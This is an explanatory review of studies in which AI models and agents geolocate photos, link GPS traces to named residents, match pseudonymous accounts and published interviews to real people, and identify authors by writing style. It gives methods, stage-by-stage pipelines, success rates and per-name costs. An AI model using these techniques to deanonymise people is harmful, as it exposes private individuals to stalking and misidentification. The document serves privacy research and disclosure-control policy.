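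Most of the photos came from older public collections, though, and the models may have seen some of them in training. To check for this, Wang and colleagues took 270 new photos in Seoul and compared the models' results on them with those on 270 Google Street View images of the city. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 24 per cent of the new photos and 29 per cent of the Street View images within a kilometre. The difference could be a sign of memorisation, but it is small enough to be due to chance, and o3 did better on the new photos.

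Running GeoTrace on all 525 photos with Gemini-3-Flash cost $95.38, or about $0.18 per photo (Shi and colleagues report about $0.17). About 135 of the answers were within a kilometre, so the total cost per success was about 71 cents. GPT-5-mini cost less per photo but was less accurate, and its cost per success was 72 cents. At these prices, an intruder could afford to try every photo in an account.

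The tests treat each photo separately, while an account may contain hundreds. If each photo had an independent 25.7 per cent chance of being placed within a kilometre, the chance of placing at least one of ten that closely would be 1 − 0.743¹⁰, or about 95 per cent. One person's photos are not independent, though, since someone who lives among identical houses will probably post many equally uninformative pictures. The intruder would also have to work out which of the ten answers was right. Agreement between several photos might help, as repeated workouts help to locate a runner's home, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

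### The choice of photos

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photos. GPT-4.1 was the best overall at precise placement, but its score depended heavily on the set. It placed within a kilometre 61 per cent of photos resembling social media posts and 19 per cent of those in the larger of two sets from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The table below compares these results with others.

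| Photos | Model | Within 1 km | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling social media posts | GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | Grainge and colleagues |
| Flickr, 237 photos | GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | Grainge and colleagues |
| Flickr, about 3,000 photos | GPT-4.1 | 19.1% | Grainge and colleagues |
| Outdoor scenes without landmarks | Gemini-3-Flash with GeoTrace | 25.7% | Shi and colleagues |
| Outdoor scenes without landmarks | GPT-5-mini, asked directly | 7.6% | Shi and colleagues |
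| Korean street views, country given | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | Wang and colleagues |

On the fourth set, 500 street views from around the world, GPT-4.1 scored only 11.6 per cent. Grainge and colleagues describe this as the share of images placed within 100 kilometres, which would make the contrast even greater. But 100 kilometres is not among the distances they say they used, so the label may be a mistake.

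The researchers conclude that models are better at identifying places centred on people than at identifying locations in general. A simpler possible explanation is that about 85 per cent of the photos resembling social media posts contain text, and a shop's name can identify a spot in a way that an empty road can't. The figure of 61 per cent is also less certain than it looks. All 25 models' scores on this set are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers used only 100 of its 1,000 photos. If so, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

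Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* comes from the same research project, which the UK AI Security Institute funded. It warns that models can now work out with striking speed and accuracy where someone took "any given photo". "Any" is an overstatement, because the best of the 25 models placed fewer than a quarter of the Flickr photos within a kilometre. But the warning is reasonable for a photo with a legible shop sign. A benchmark average doesn't show how much a person's risk depends on which photos they post.

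### The pull of Seoul

Where people live also affects how easily a model can place their photos. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 Street View images from South Korea, a quarter of them from Seoul. They told the models which country the images came from. On average, the models placed 37 per cent of urban scenes within 20 kilometres of their true location, but only 14 per cent of rural ones. Residential areas and natural settings were the hardest to place within shorter distances, and tourist landmarks were the easiest.

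In many of the wrong guesses, the models mistook a smaller city for Seoul. The researchers measured this tendency by calculating the entropy of the cities each model named, which is higher when guesses are spread over more places. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.06 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 33 cities. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open Chinese model, scored 1.91 bits, equivalent to fewer than four cities.

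A model that tends to guess Seoul will seem accurate if the test photos come from Seoul. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, came within 20 kilometres for 97 per cent of the Seoul images, compared with 78 per cent for Gemini. Combined with the results for the whole country, these figures imply that Gemini did better outside Seoul, where it came within 20 kilometres for about 30 per cent of the images, compared with about 12 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano.

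When a photo contains no clues, guessing the largest city is sensible because many people live there. But even a correct answer of "Seoul" then adds little to what someone could guess without the photo. Guessing this way gives people in smaller towns some protection, but it also produces more false leads pointing to people in the largest city.

### What a caption adds

People often post photos with a short caption. Wang and colleagues had o3 write two Korean captions for each image, one that described the mood or activity without naming the place and one that included the place name. Native speakers thought a person had written 63 per cent of a sample of 120 captions, so the captions were fairly realistic.

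| Share within 1 km | Photo alone | With vague caption | With caption naming the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| o3 | 9.9% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.1% | 2.9% | 21.9% |

The vague captions helped some models slightly and misled others. Wang and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "a convenience store near a subway" leads models to look for irrelevant details in the picture. The captions that named the place made a much larger difference. The researchers did not test the captions without the photos, so we don't know how much the picture contributed once the caption named the place. If a caption names a small park, an ordinary map search may be enough to find it.

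### Rooms and possessions

Many photos posted online show a room, a pet or a meal and no people. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected such photos from Reddit. They labelled each photo with what they could infer about the person who posted it, using web searches if necessary, and dropped any label that the person's last 100 comments contradicted. This left 554 labels for eight attributes, including 77 for where the person lived. Fewer than 10 per cent of the labels came from photos that showed any part of a person.

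GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, named at least the right country for 87.0 per cent of the home-location labels. Its accuracy was 58.4 per cent when it had to match the full detail of the label, which could be a city or a state. Letting the model enlarge parts of the photo raised this second figure by 6.5 percentage points. In one photo of a kitchen, it picked out a document that was too small to read, enlarged it and found a Colorado tax form.

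The gap between the two figures matters because many Reddit users are American, so guessing "United States" would often be right. With only 77 labels, the lower figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. As in the experiment with Reddit comments, it excludes cases where the researchers themselves could not infer a location.

Possessions in a photo may also reveal where their owner grew up rather than where the photo was taken. In another example, GPT-4V placed a dormitory in Wisconsin, the Green Bay Packers' home state, because of a team logo on the wall. But the team has fans elsewhere, and a student may have brought the logo from a home in another state. Similarly, a Spaniard's vocabulary can reveal where they grew up even after they move to Mexico.

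The cost had already fallen far by 2024. Labelling the photos took the researchers about 40 hours, which they value at $1,400, while GPT-4V processed them all in five minutes for $12, or about 2 cents per inference. The prediction about cheaper attempts therefore holds for photos as well as text.

### Searching the web and matching interiors

So far, the models have mostly relied on what they learned in training. Web search lets them look up details, which seems to help most at short distances. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini access to the web but not the rest of their procedure, the share of images it placed within a kilometre rose from 7.6 to 11.1 per cent, while the share within 25 kilometres fell slightly, from 39.2 to 37.5 per cent. General knowledge may be enough to recognise a city, but finding one branch of a shop takes a directory or a map. Luo and colleagues saw a larger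 gain on 50 Street View images from across the United States. With web search and other tools, o3 placed 34 per cent of them within 1,850 feet, compared with 16 per cent without those tools. However, the difference is only nine images, and all 50 were already online.

An agent can also search with the picture itself. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one that could look for similar images on the web, read the pages they appeared on and try again if the evidence was weak. When their results are added up across difficulty levels, o3 named the right city for about 283 of 1,000 Flickr photos by itself and 301 as part of the agent. A simpler version that always used the image search got 304, so the agent's more elaborate planning does not seem to have helped much.

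The agent answered much more often, but for photos that the researchers rated difficult, only about one in five of the additional answers was right. The share of "unknown" answers for these photos fell from 46 to 23 per cent, while the share with the right country rose only from 36 to 40 per cent. If every answer other than "unknown" named a country, precision fell from about 65 to 52 per cent.

A model can place a photograph by linkage, such as finding a matching picture with a known location, or by inference from general knowledge, such as recognising a style of architecture. Web search makes the two harder to separate, because a model may infer the country from the road markings and then link three shop signs to a list of stores. The model can then use auxiliary information beyond what it learned in training.

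Raven, a tool for police, is closer to pure linkage. Under its former name, GeoSpy, it was the most accurate of the existing systems that Liu and colleagues compared, placing 25 per cent of photos within a kilometre. GPT-4o managed 23 per cent when told to reason step by step. In October 2026, however, reports described Raven as able to match photos of interiors to property listings. A general-purpose model might recognise a kitchen as Californian from its appliances and the view, but a match with an estate agent's photo of the same kitchen can give the address.

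The listings play the same role as the voter list used to put names to hospital records, except that they supply an address instead of a name. The method can fail if nobody has ever advertised the home or if the owner has replaced the kitchen. Fifty flats in a new building may also have identical kitchens, in which case a match would not reveal which flat is in the photo. But if all the matching kitchens are in that building, the match would still reveal the building. The 4-anonymous table had the same weakness, because all the cyclists in it lived in Bristol.

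Linkage also differs from inference because a custodian may be able to prevent it. A property website, for example, could delete interior photos once a home has sold, though copies might survive elsewhere. No custodian controls the general knowledge that lets a model recognise a Californian street.

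## GPS records traced to named residents

Someone who studies a comment or a photo usually has an account and wants to know where its owner lives, whereas a phone's GPS record already contains the home but lacks the name. Data brokers collect and sell such records from hundreds of millions of smartphones. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) mentions one broker's file that journalists documented, with more than 50 billion positions from 12 million US phones. Brokers typically remove the names and call the data anonymous, but leave the positions in full detail.

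### Why a few points single people out

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million mobile phone users. The records gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four such points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the users. This is mainly because each point rules out most of the users who fit the previous ones. If one user in 100 was near a given antenna at a given hour, and the points were independent, four of them would fit only one person in 100 million. Real points are not independent, since neighbours often commute to the same places, but four still leave very few candidates.

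Making location data coarser protects people surprisingly little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so halving uniqueness would take data about a thousand times as coarse (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected that people stand out less in larger files. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a file of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on a million phone users. Two points singled out 86 per cent of people in a sample of 200,000. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one double. In a one-fifth sample, the double is missing 80 per cent of the time, so if a share u of the full million is unique, the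 share that looks unique in the sample is

u + 0.8(1 − u).

Setting this equal to 0.86 gives u = 30 per cent, but the true figure was 69 per cent. People who are not unique often share their points with many others rather than just one, and then even a small sample shows that they are not unique.

The researchers estimate from their model that four points would single out 93 per cent of people in a file of 60 million. The lower bound they could prove, under some assumptions, is only 22 per cent with four points but 87 per cent with five.

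All these tests drew the intruder's known points from the same record the intruder was supposed to find, so the points matched exactly. A real intruder might learn from a post that someone was in a certain café on Tuesday, a visit the phone may not have recorded. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) reports that a few points can be enough to identify someone even when those points are not in the stored data, because GPS is so precise.

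### Home and work

Home and work locations are particularly revealing together, since a phone returns to both almost every day. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used artificial records that the US Census Bureau had modelled on the homes and workplaces of 103 million workers. At least half of the workers shared their combination of home and work census blocks with no one else. When each location was known only by census tract, or to within about a kilometre, the median worker was one of 21 people with the same pair. At the county level, the median worker was one of 34,980.

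A typical tract is home to about 1,500 workers. Adding the tract where someone works therefore reduces the number of people who match about seventyfold, which is equivalent to six bits of information. People who work close to home are harder to identify because more of their neighbours have the same home and work tracts, but 94 per cent of the workers worked outside their home tract.

Leaving out the name of the city does not prevent this. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) examined a public file of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. Its custodian had replaced the coordinates with squares on an unlabelled grid and the dates with day numbers. The distribution of people across the grid matched the population map of Nagoya better than that of any other large Japanese city. Five weekdays without the usual commuting matched the public holidays of autumn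 2019, including one for the emperor's enthronement, and activity collapsed on the day a typhoon struck. About 68 per cent of the people had a combination of home and workplace that nobody else in the file shared. Adding one more place they visited often raised this to about 91 per cent. The researchers stopped there for ethical reasons and named nobody.

### Unique but not yet named

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, object to treating figures like these as rates of re-identification. They were responding to a later study by de Montjoye's group, which measured uniqueness in credit card records. Someone who is unique in a sample may match other people outside it. The Japanese file, for example, covers 100,000 people in a region of several million, so many of its unique pairs are probably not unique among all residents.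 Even when someone is unique in the whole population, identifying them requires linking their record to a source that includes names, such as Sweeney's voter list.

Golle and Partridge accept the second point, but they advise custodians to assume that someone will find the link, because nobody knows in advance which sources an intruder will have. This assumption is safer, but it overstates what intruders have managed in practice. The 2018 survey *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* describes a comparison of seven leading methods for matching movement records to people. The best succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on real data, far less often than one would expect from the uniqueness figures.

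### Krumm's 172 drivers

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried to identify drivers by name from their GPS records. He lent GPS receivers to colleagues at Microsoft and their families, who kept them in their cars for at least two weeks, and he used the records of 172 drivers. He estimated where each driver lived with simple rules, such as taking the last place the car stopped each day, then looked up the nearest entry in a free online phone book. With the best rules, he named nine drivers correctly, or about 5 per cent.

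The rules found homes fairly well. The best had a median error of 61 metres, though on many streets that is several doors away. The service that then converted coordinates into addresses assigned only 1.2 per cent of the points to the driver's own address, even after Krumm allowed for the time the car was parked. The drivers were surely at home more than that, so he suspected the service was at fault, probably because it estimated house numbers from the distance along the street.

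The phone book also limited the attack. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, he found the right name for only 33 per cent. Another 43 per cent of the addresses had no entry, 11 per cent were listed under somebody else's name and 13 per cent were in buildings with several homes. With this phone book, even a perfect method of finding homes could have named only about 57 of the drivers. Krumm's attack named roughly one in six of those.

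Krumm does not report how many wrong names the searches produced. If they returned a name for most drivers, the nine correct names were mixed with many wrong ones, and he notes that an intruder might have no way to tell which were correct.

### Forty-three people in Switzerland

In June 2026, Thees and colleagues repeated the attempt with an agent in place of the fixed rules and the phone book. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let them use their home and work addresses for this purpose. They did not select participants by how easy they were to find online.

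The researchers simulated three weeks of GPS points for each participant rather than tracking anyone's phone. They scattered the points around the person's true home and, if there was one, true workplace, then added invented leisure stops, gaps and timing errors. To make the records realistic, they examined a real broker's file, without identifying anyone in it.

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first inferred the person's home and workplace from the times of the GPS points, then looked for the addresses and building types. Next, it searched public registers, directories and websites for someone who matched both places, and looked for independent confirmation. It stopped if the evidence became too weak at any stage. It could not use fake accounts or contact anyone. The researchers have withheld the code, prompts and simulated records to make misuse harder.

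They also searched the web themselves to judge how far each person could be identified from public sources. The table compares their judgement with what the agent did.

| Researchers' judgement | Agent named a person | Agent named only a household | Agent named nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person can be named | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Only the household can be named | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither can be named | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 14 | 16 |
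| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agent correctly named 18 of the 43 people, a recall of 42 per cent, or 72 per cent of the 25 who could be named. Only one of the 19 names it gave was wrong, a precision of 95 per cent, but with so few names the true precision could plausibly be as low as about 75 per cent. Errors also affect the people wrongly identified. In one case the agent linked a stranger to someone else's movements, and in another it misread the house number and chose the wrong household.

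The agent's high precision may be the most important change since 2007. Krumm's attack could not recognise a weak match, whereas the agent gave no name for most of the people it could not identify. An intruder with the agent's list of 19 names could act on any of them with some confidence.

Each attempt cost $2.24 on average, took 17 minutes of computing time and needed no supervision. Including the failures, each correct name cost about $5.35. At $2.24 per attempt, trying all 12 million phones in the broker's file would cost about $27 million, but trying only those that spend the working day at one particular site would cost much less.

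### Houses and flats

Twenty-one of the participants lived in buildings with a single household, and 22 in buildings with several. The coordinates of a detached house lead to one address and one family, and the workplace may then show which family member carries the phone. In a block of flats, many phones are at almost the same coordinates overnight, and these do not reveal the floor or the flat. Residents are therefore hidden among one another, much as k-anonymity requires, although no data custodian arranged this protection.

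The researchers built this into the agent's rules. The agent looked up each home in the Swiss federal register of buildings and dwellings, which records the type of building and the number of homes in it. If the home was a single-family house, the agent was allowed to name a person. In a small shared building, it could normally only narrow the search to a group of possible residents, and it might stop searching if the home was in a large block.

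Some of the protection came from the agent's caution. It had found the correct name for two of the five people it could have named but did not. It held back because it could not confirm the workplace or because the home seemed to be in a shared building. An intruder less worried about mistakes would have accepted both names, along with more wrong ones. Thees and colleagues do not report results by type of building, but at least four of the 25 people they judged could be named must have lived in shared buildings, because only 21 people lived in single-household ones.

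Knowing where someone works can identify them even if they live in a large block of flats. In an invented example, 60 working adults live in a block, and one in 1,000 of the city's workers has the same employer as the phone's owner. The expected number of other residents with that employer is 59/1,000, or about 0.06, so home and work together would almost always fit only one resident, as Golle and Partridge's results would suggest. Living in a large block then protects that person only as long as the intruder cannot find out who lives there and where they work.

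### How far the Swiss result carries

The 43 participants were a convenience sample, so the 42 per cent is not an estimate for the Swiss population. Of the 43, 33 were named on a company's website, 32 had a LinkedIn profile and 19 were in a public residential register. People in the register were easier to name. A retired person in no directory would be much harder to name, as would someone in a country without a public register of buildings, although many countries have one.

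Real GPS records could be easier or harder to trace than the simulated ones. Their positions may be less accurate, which would make the exact house harder to find. But they also contain real leisure stops, such as a weekly visit to a sports club that publishes its members' names. The simulated leisure stops were invented, so they could only mislead the agent.

AI does not explain all of the rise from 5 per cent in 2007 to 42 per cent. Krumm's drivers may have parked down the street, whereas the simulated points surrounded the true address. Maps and online directories have also improved. Thees and colleagues did not run a simpler program on the same records, so the agent's contribution is unknown. They also did not time human investigators, though they expect a person would need longer and have to pay attention throughout.

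They ran each case only once, so the agent might name a somewhat different set of people on a second attempt. Directory sites try to block automated visitors, so a larger campaign could run into limits that 43 searches did not. Stronger models have appeared since, but safety training may lead a model to refuse such a task.

### Anonymity that depends on effort

Thees and colleagues argue that much of disclosure control practice has relied on re-identification being possible but too laborious to be worth it. German law makes this assumption explicit. Merz, Vorgrimler and Zwick (2005), in *De facto anonymised microdata file on income tax statistics 1998*, recount that from 1981 the statistical offices could give researchers individual records only if identification was absolutely impossible. Hardly any useful file met this standard. In 1987, parliament relaxed the standard for research institutions,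 allowing them to receive records that could be attributed to a person "only with an excessive amount of time, expenses and manpower". Statisticians call this de facto anonymity. Under European data protection law, whether a person is identifiable similarly depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

The idea can be written as a simple comparison. An intruder gains from an attempt if

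p × B > c,

where p is the chance of success, B is what a correct name is worth to the intruder and c is the cost of an attempt. With the Swiss figures, the attempt pays once a name is worth more than $5.35. If an investigator needed three hours at $20 an hour (an invented figure) and succeeded equally often, the name would have to be worth more than $143. The lower figure leaves out the cost of obtaining the data and building the system, but an intruder pays for those once and can spread the cost over many targets.

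Custodians who rely on this comparison have to repeat it as c falls, even for files they released years ago. Many agencies already treat an attempt as certain in the formula for risk, so they have less to revise. They still need to reconsider the chance of success, because an agent can search far more than a phone book.

Thees and colleagues want custodians to test their releases against agents, and to replace claims of de facto anonymity with techniques that carry formal guarantees. The second demand is hard to meet for movement data. Mishra and colleagues tried a relative of differential privacy that adds random error to each position, which makes nearby places hard to tell apart. With the error set for a radius of one kilometre, the Japanese file still matched Nagoya best. Repeated visits also weaken the protection of a home. If each position is off by about a kilometre in a random direction,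 the average of 400 positions recorded at the same house is off by only about 1,000/√400 = 50 metres. Settings strong enough to prevent such leakage made the file nearly useless for studying how people move. Krumm needed errors of about five kilometres to hide almost all of his drivers' addresses.

A custodian can instead publish counts of people, as a census does, or restrict who receives the records. Farzanehfar and colleagues suggest that regulators might ban the uncontrolled release of individual movement records whose only protection is the removal of identifying details. The German rule of 1987 already restricted who could receive records, since it applied only to institutions doing independent research. Easier attempts to identify people are most dangerous when a data broker sells records to any paying customer, because there is no such safeguard.

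## Pseudonymous accounts and interviews linked to named people

A GPS record leads to a house, which often reveals a name. A pseudonymous account rarely gives an address, so anyone trying to identify its owner has to start from what the posts imply about the owner's city, job and age. The inferred city is then a quasi-identifier, because it rules out everyone who lives elsewhere.

### From a city to a name

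Once we know that the writer of the hook-turn comment is in Melbourne, about 22 more bits are needed to identify them. The table continues the count for a writer who also talks about work. The shares are invented, and each applies to the people left in the row above, so overlapping facts aren't counted twice.

| Fact learned | Share who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Melbourne | – | – | 5,000,000 |
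| Is a structural engineer | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 5,000 |
| Is aged 30 to 34 | 1 in 8 | 3.0 | 625 |
| Works for a particular firm | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| Studied at a particular university | 1 in 25 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The job and the employer provide most of the identifying information here. Age and sex provide less, as population figures for Pittsburgh in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* illustrate. The metropolitan area has about 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49, of whom 70,000 are women aged 25 to 29, so learning that one of these adults is a woman in that age range adds only 3.6 bits.

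Such counts are rough. The rule of thumb that 33 bits can identify anyone on Earth assumes that all combinations of facts are equally common. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, calculate that facts worth 40 bits on average could identify between 45 and 99 per cent of the world's population, depending on how unevenly the combinations are spread. If only one engineer fits, the name might come from a staff page or a LinkedIn profile.

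### The Netflix ratings

In 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record. Their program compared the known ratings with every record, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if that match scored well above the second best.

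Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68 per cent if the dates were accurate to within three days. For the rest, two ratings reduced the information still needed from 19 bits to about 3, equivalent to about eight candidates.

To apply k-anonymity, the custodian must decide in advance which attributes are quasi-identifiers. This is a problem with film ratings, because any title can be a quasi-identifier if the intruder knows that the subscriber watched it.

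The researchers took the ratings behind these success rates from the records themselves. They also tried an outside source, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb, and found very strong matches for two of them, but they could not confirm either match.

Designing the attack originally took specialists. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents only general instructions and pools of 1,000 Netflix records. With two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 53 per cent, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the original method. With eight ratings, all the methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time, so the agents' main advantage was that nobody had to write a matching program.

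### What a model adds at each stage

Netflix's data were already in a neat table, unlike the posts on a forum. In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divided the task of linking posts to people into four stages:

- **Extract:** a model condenses a person's posts into a short profile of their job, city, interests and so on.
- **Search:** a program represents each profile as a list of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers, and shortlists the closest candidates.
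- **Reason:** a model compares the candidates on the shortlist and picks one or none.
- **Calibrate:** the system rates how likely each match is, so that it can discard the weak ones.

The Netflix attack also searched for similar records and discarded weak matches, but it needed structured data and could not re-examine a shortlist in more detail.

The researchers tested the stages on 987 people with LinkedIn profiles by searching for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

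| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search, reason and calibrate | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The last two stages made the greatest difference when errors had to be rare. But the rise from 0.1 to 45.1 per cent exaggerates how much AI contributed, because the adapted Netflix attack was a weak baseline. It reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as companies and programming languages, and it also used a model to extract them from the posts.

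A few more errors could also change the 45.1 per cent figure considerably, because it represents about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones. In a separate analysis of the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33 per cent for what appears to be the same pool and precision.

In another experiment, an agent searched the open web for the owners of 338 Hacker News accounts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, which is a recall of 67 per cent at 90 per cent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The Swiss experiment with GPS records had a similar cost, $5.35.

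### Why the test accounts were easier

All 338 account holders had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages, and the researchers needed these links to check the answers. They used a model to remove names, links and usernames from the profiles, but kept employers, universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Someone who wanted to stay hidden would probably have mentioned fewer of these details, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts are much harder to identify.

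Results on Reddit were weaker. The agent named 13 of 25 academics whose usernames had contained their real names, and got five wrong. It named 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, and got one wrong. Many of the career posts discussed software in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

Lermen and colleagues argue that their tests may overstate recall, but that an attacker should not make wrong guesses more often on ordinary accounts. Even if this is true, precision could still fall, because it depends on how many accounts have a match to find. Their formula for it is

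precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N).

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. T and F are the shares of those accounts that the method matches correctly and wrongly, and N is the share of all other accounts that it matches to a candidate. If T is 50 per cent and F and N are both 2 per cent, precision is 96 per cent when π is 100 per cent, 71 per cent when π is 10 per cent, and 20 per cent when π is 1 per cent.

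An attacker can respond by accepting only the strongest matches. Lermen and colleagues tested matching on Reddit users' histories, each split into an earlier and a later profile. They calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, recall would still be at least 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision. Their data are too limited to establish this. They tested about 5,000 accounts without a match, and a single false match among them would have reduced the calculated precision to about 4 per cent. The result therefore depends on there being no false matches in the test, but even with none, the true false-match rate could be up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who tried 10,000 accounts might have a 9 per cent chance of finding the one real match and also match six accounts to the wrong people.

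A larger pool of candidates also makes matching harder. On Hacker News, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate this trend to predict 27 per cent recall with 100 million candidates. Rocher and colleagues found that such simple extrapolations can be badly wrong, because the success rate sometimes drops sharply. In their example, a method that identifies 99 per cent of people in a group of 100 and 80 per cent in a group of 1,000 would identify only 21 per cent in a group of 10,000. Recall on Hacker News declined gradually over the range measured, but 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest pool tested.

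### Anthropic's published interviews

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, after removing some identifying details. An AI system conducted the interviews and began those with the 125 scientists by asking about a recent research project. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found 24 scientists who mentioned published work, and an agent with web search linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

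A research project is an effective quasi-identifier because few people work on the same narrow problem with the same methods. Matching an interview to a thesis identifies the interviewee, because a thesis has one author, but matching it to a joint paper only narrows the possibilities to its co-authors. The six matches, about 5 per cent of the scientists, may therefore identify fewer than six people.

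In a seventh case, the project had probably not been published yet, but the agent found earlier papers by much the same team. Li expects more interviews to become identifiable as papers appear, which fits the prediction about auxiliary information, since nobody can set a limit on how much of it there will be.

Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 and judged that they had identified nine, with two wrong answers. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 (3.4 per cent) that led to the same person in at least three of four runs. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against a list of participants, and an agent can make the same mistake in several runs.

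Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details as a courtesy, not as a privacy safeguard. But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Consent offers limited protection if people are poor judges of what their words reveal, as Wang and Feamster's participants were.

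### Web search, memory and masked names

To create a test with known answers, Wen and Li used a model to write 822 fictional interviews about real people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The model based each interview on web pages about the person and hinted at identifying details instead of stating them. Reviewers then removed any remaining names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

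The researchers tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Three of the models could do so in 15 to 28 per cent of the interviews without searching the web, evidently because they had learned enough about these people in training to identify them from a description.

Web search helped models both to find names and to confirm them. In 22 per cent of the interviews, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, searched for the correct name before any result had shown it. In another 19 per cent, it searched for the name only after a result had mentioned it. When the test was repeated without web access, the model identified 81 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second. The hardest part was finding a search result that contained the name. Even the best model did so for only 53 per cent of the interviews, but once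 the name had appeared, the models answered correctly 91 per cent of the time.

The models' confidence was often a useful guide to whether an answer was correct, unlike in the earlier experiment on guessing an author's age. For six of the combinations, at least 89 per cent of the high-confidence answers were correct, so an intruder could keep these and ignore the rest. This would not work with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because fewer than half of the answers it rated "high" were correct.

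Models can also recognise people by how they write. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. It named the correct reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 scientific peer reviews that had never been public, and the correct account for 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Accuracy depended on how much of the author's writing the model had seen in training. In January 2025, Rocher and colleagues expected writing style to identify only a few unusual authors among a country's internet users, a forecast that now looks out of date for people who publish a lot.

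Masking names does little against any of these methods. Wen and Li ran a standard program that removes names of people, places and organisations on 143 of the fictional interviews. At least one of 12 model set-ups still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of them. The program changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters in the text, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and its dates. Replacing the clues with false ones worked better, reducing average accuracy from 75 to 34 per cent, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

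The 85.3 per cent applies only to the 143 interviews in the sample, which the researchers chose from those that at least one model had already identified. The sample seems to have favoured easy cases. Before masking, the five best set-ups each named at least 95 per cent of the people in the sample, but no more than about 78 per cent of all the people whom any model had identified. An intruder who used all 12 set-ups would also have to work out which answer was right.

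### How much depends on location

None of these studies removed only the location to see how much accuracy fell. Ko and colleagues describe how location helped in one case, in which an agent examined 30 ChatGPT conversations from a research group with at most 12 users. The agent used an approximate location and an affiliation to define a broad set of candidates, narrowed the set by role and research topic, and then used publications and dated events to settle on one person. Most of the other conversations supported only a broad description, and the agent named nobody else.

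Linking accounts does not always require location. Lermen and colleagues also divided the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, containing only opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, their method linked 8.5 per cent of the pairs. The share was 3 per cent for users whose profiles had one film in common and 48 per cent for those with at least ten in common, which is consistent with the prediction about repeated releases. When the researchers instead split users' histories by date and kept details such as cities, jobs and hobbies, the method linked 67 per cent. Location may have contributed to the higher share, but so may the amount of text, since each of these profiles drew on at least 100 comments.

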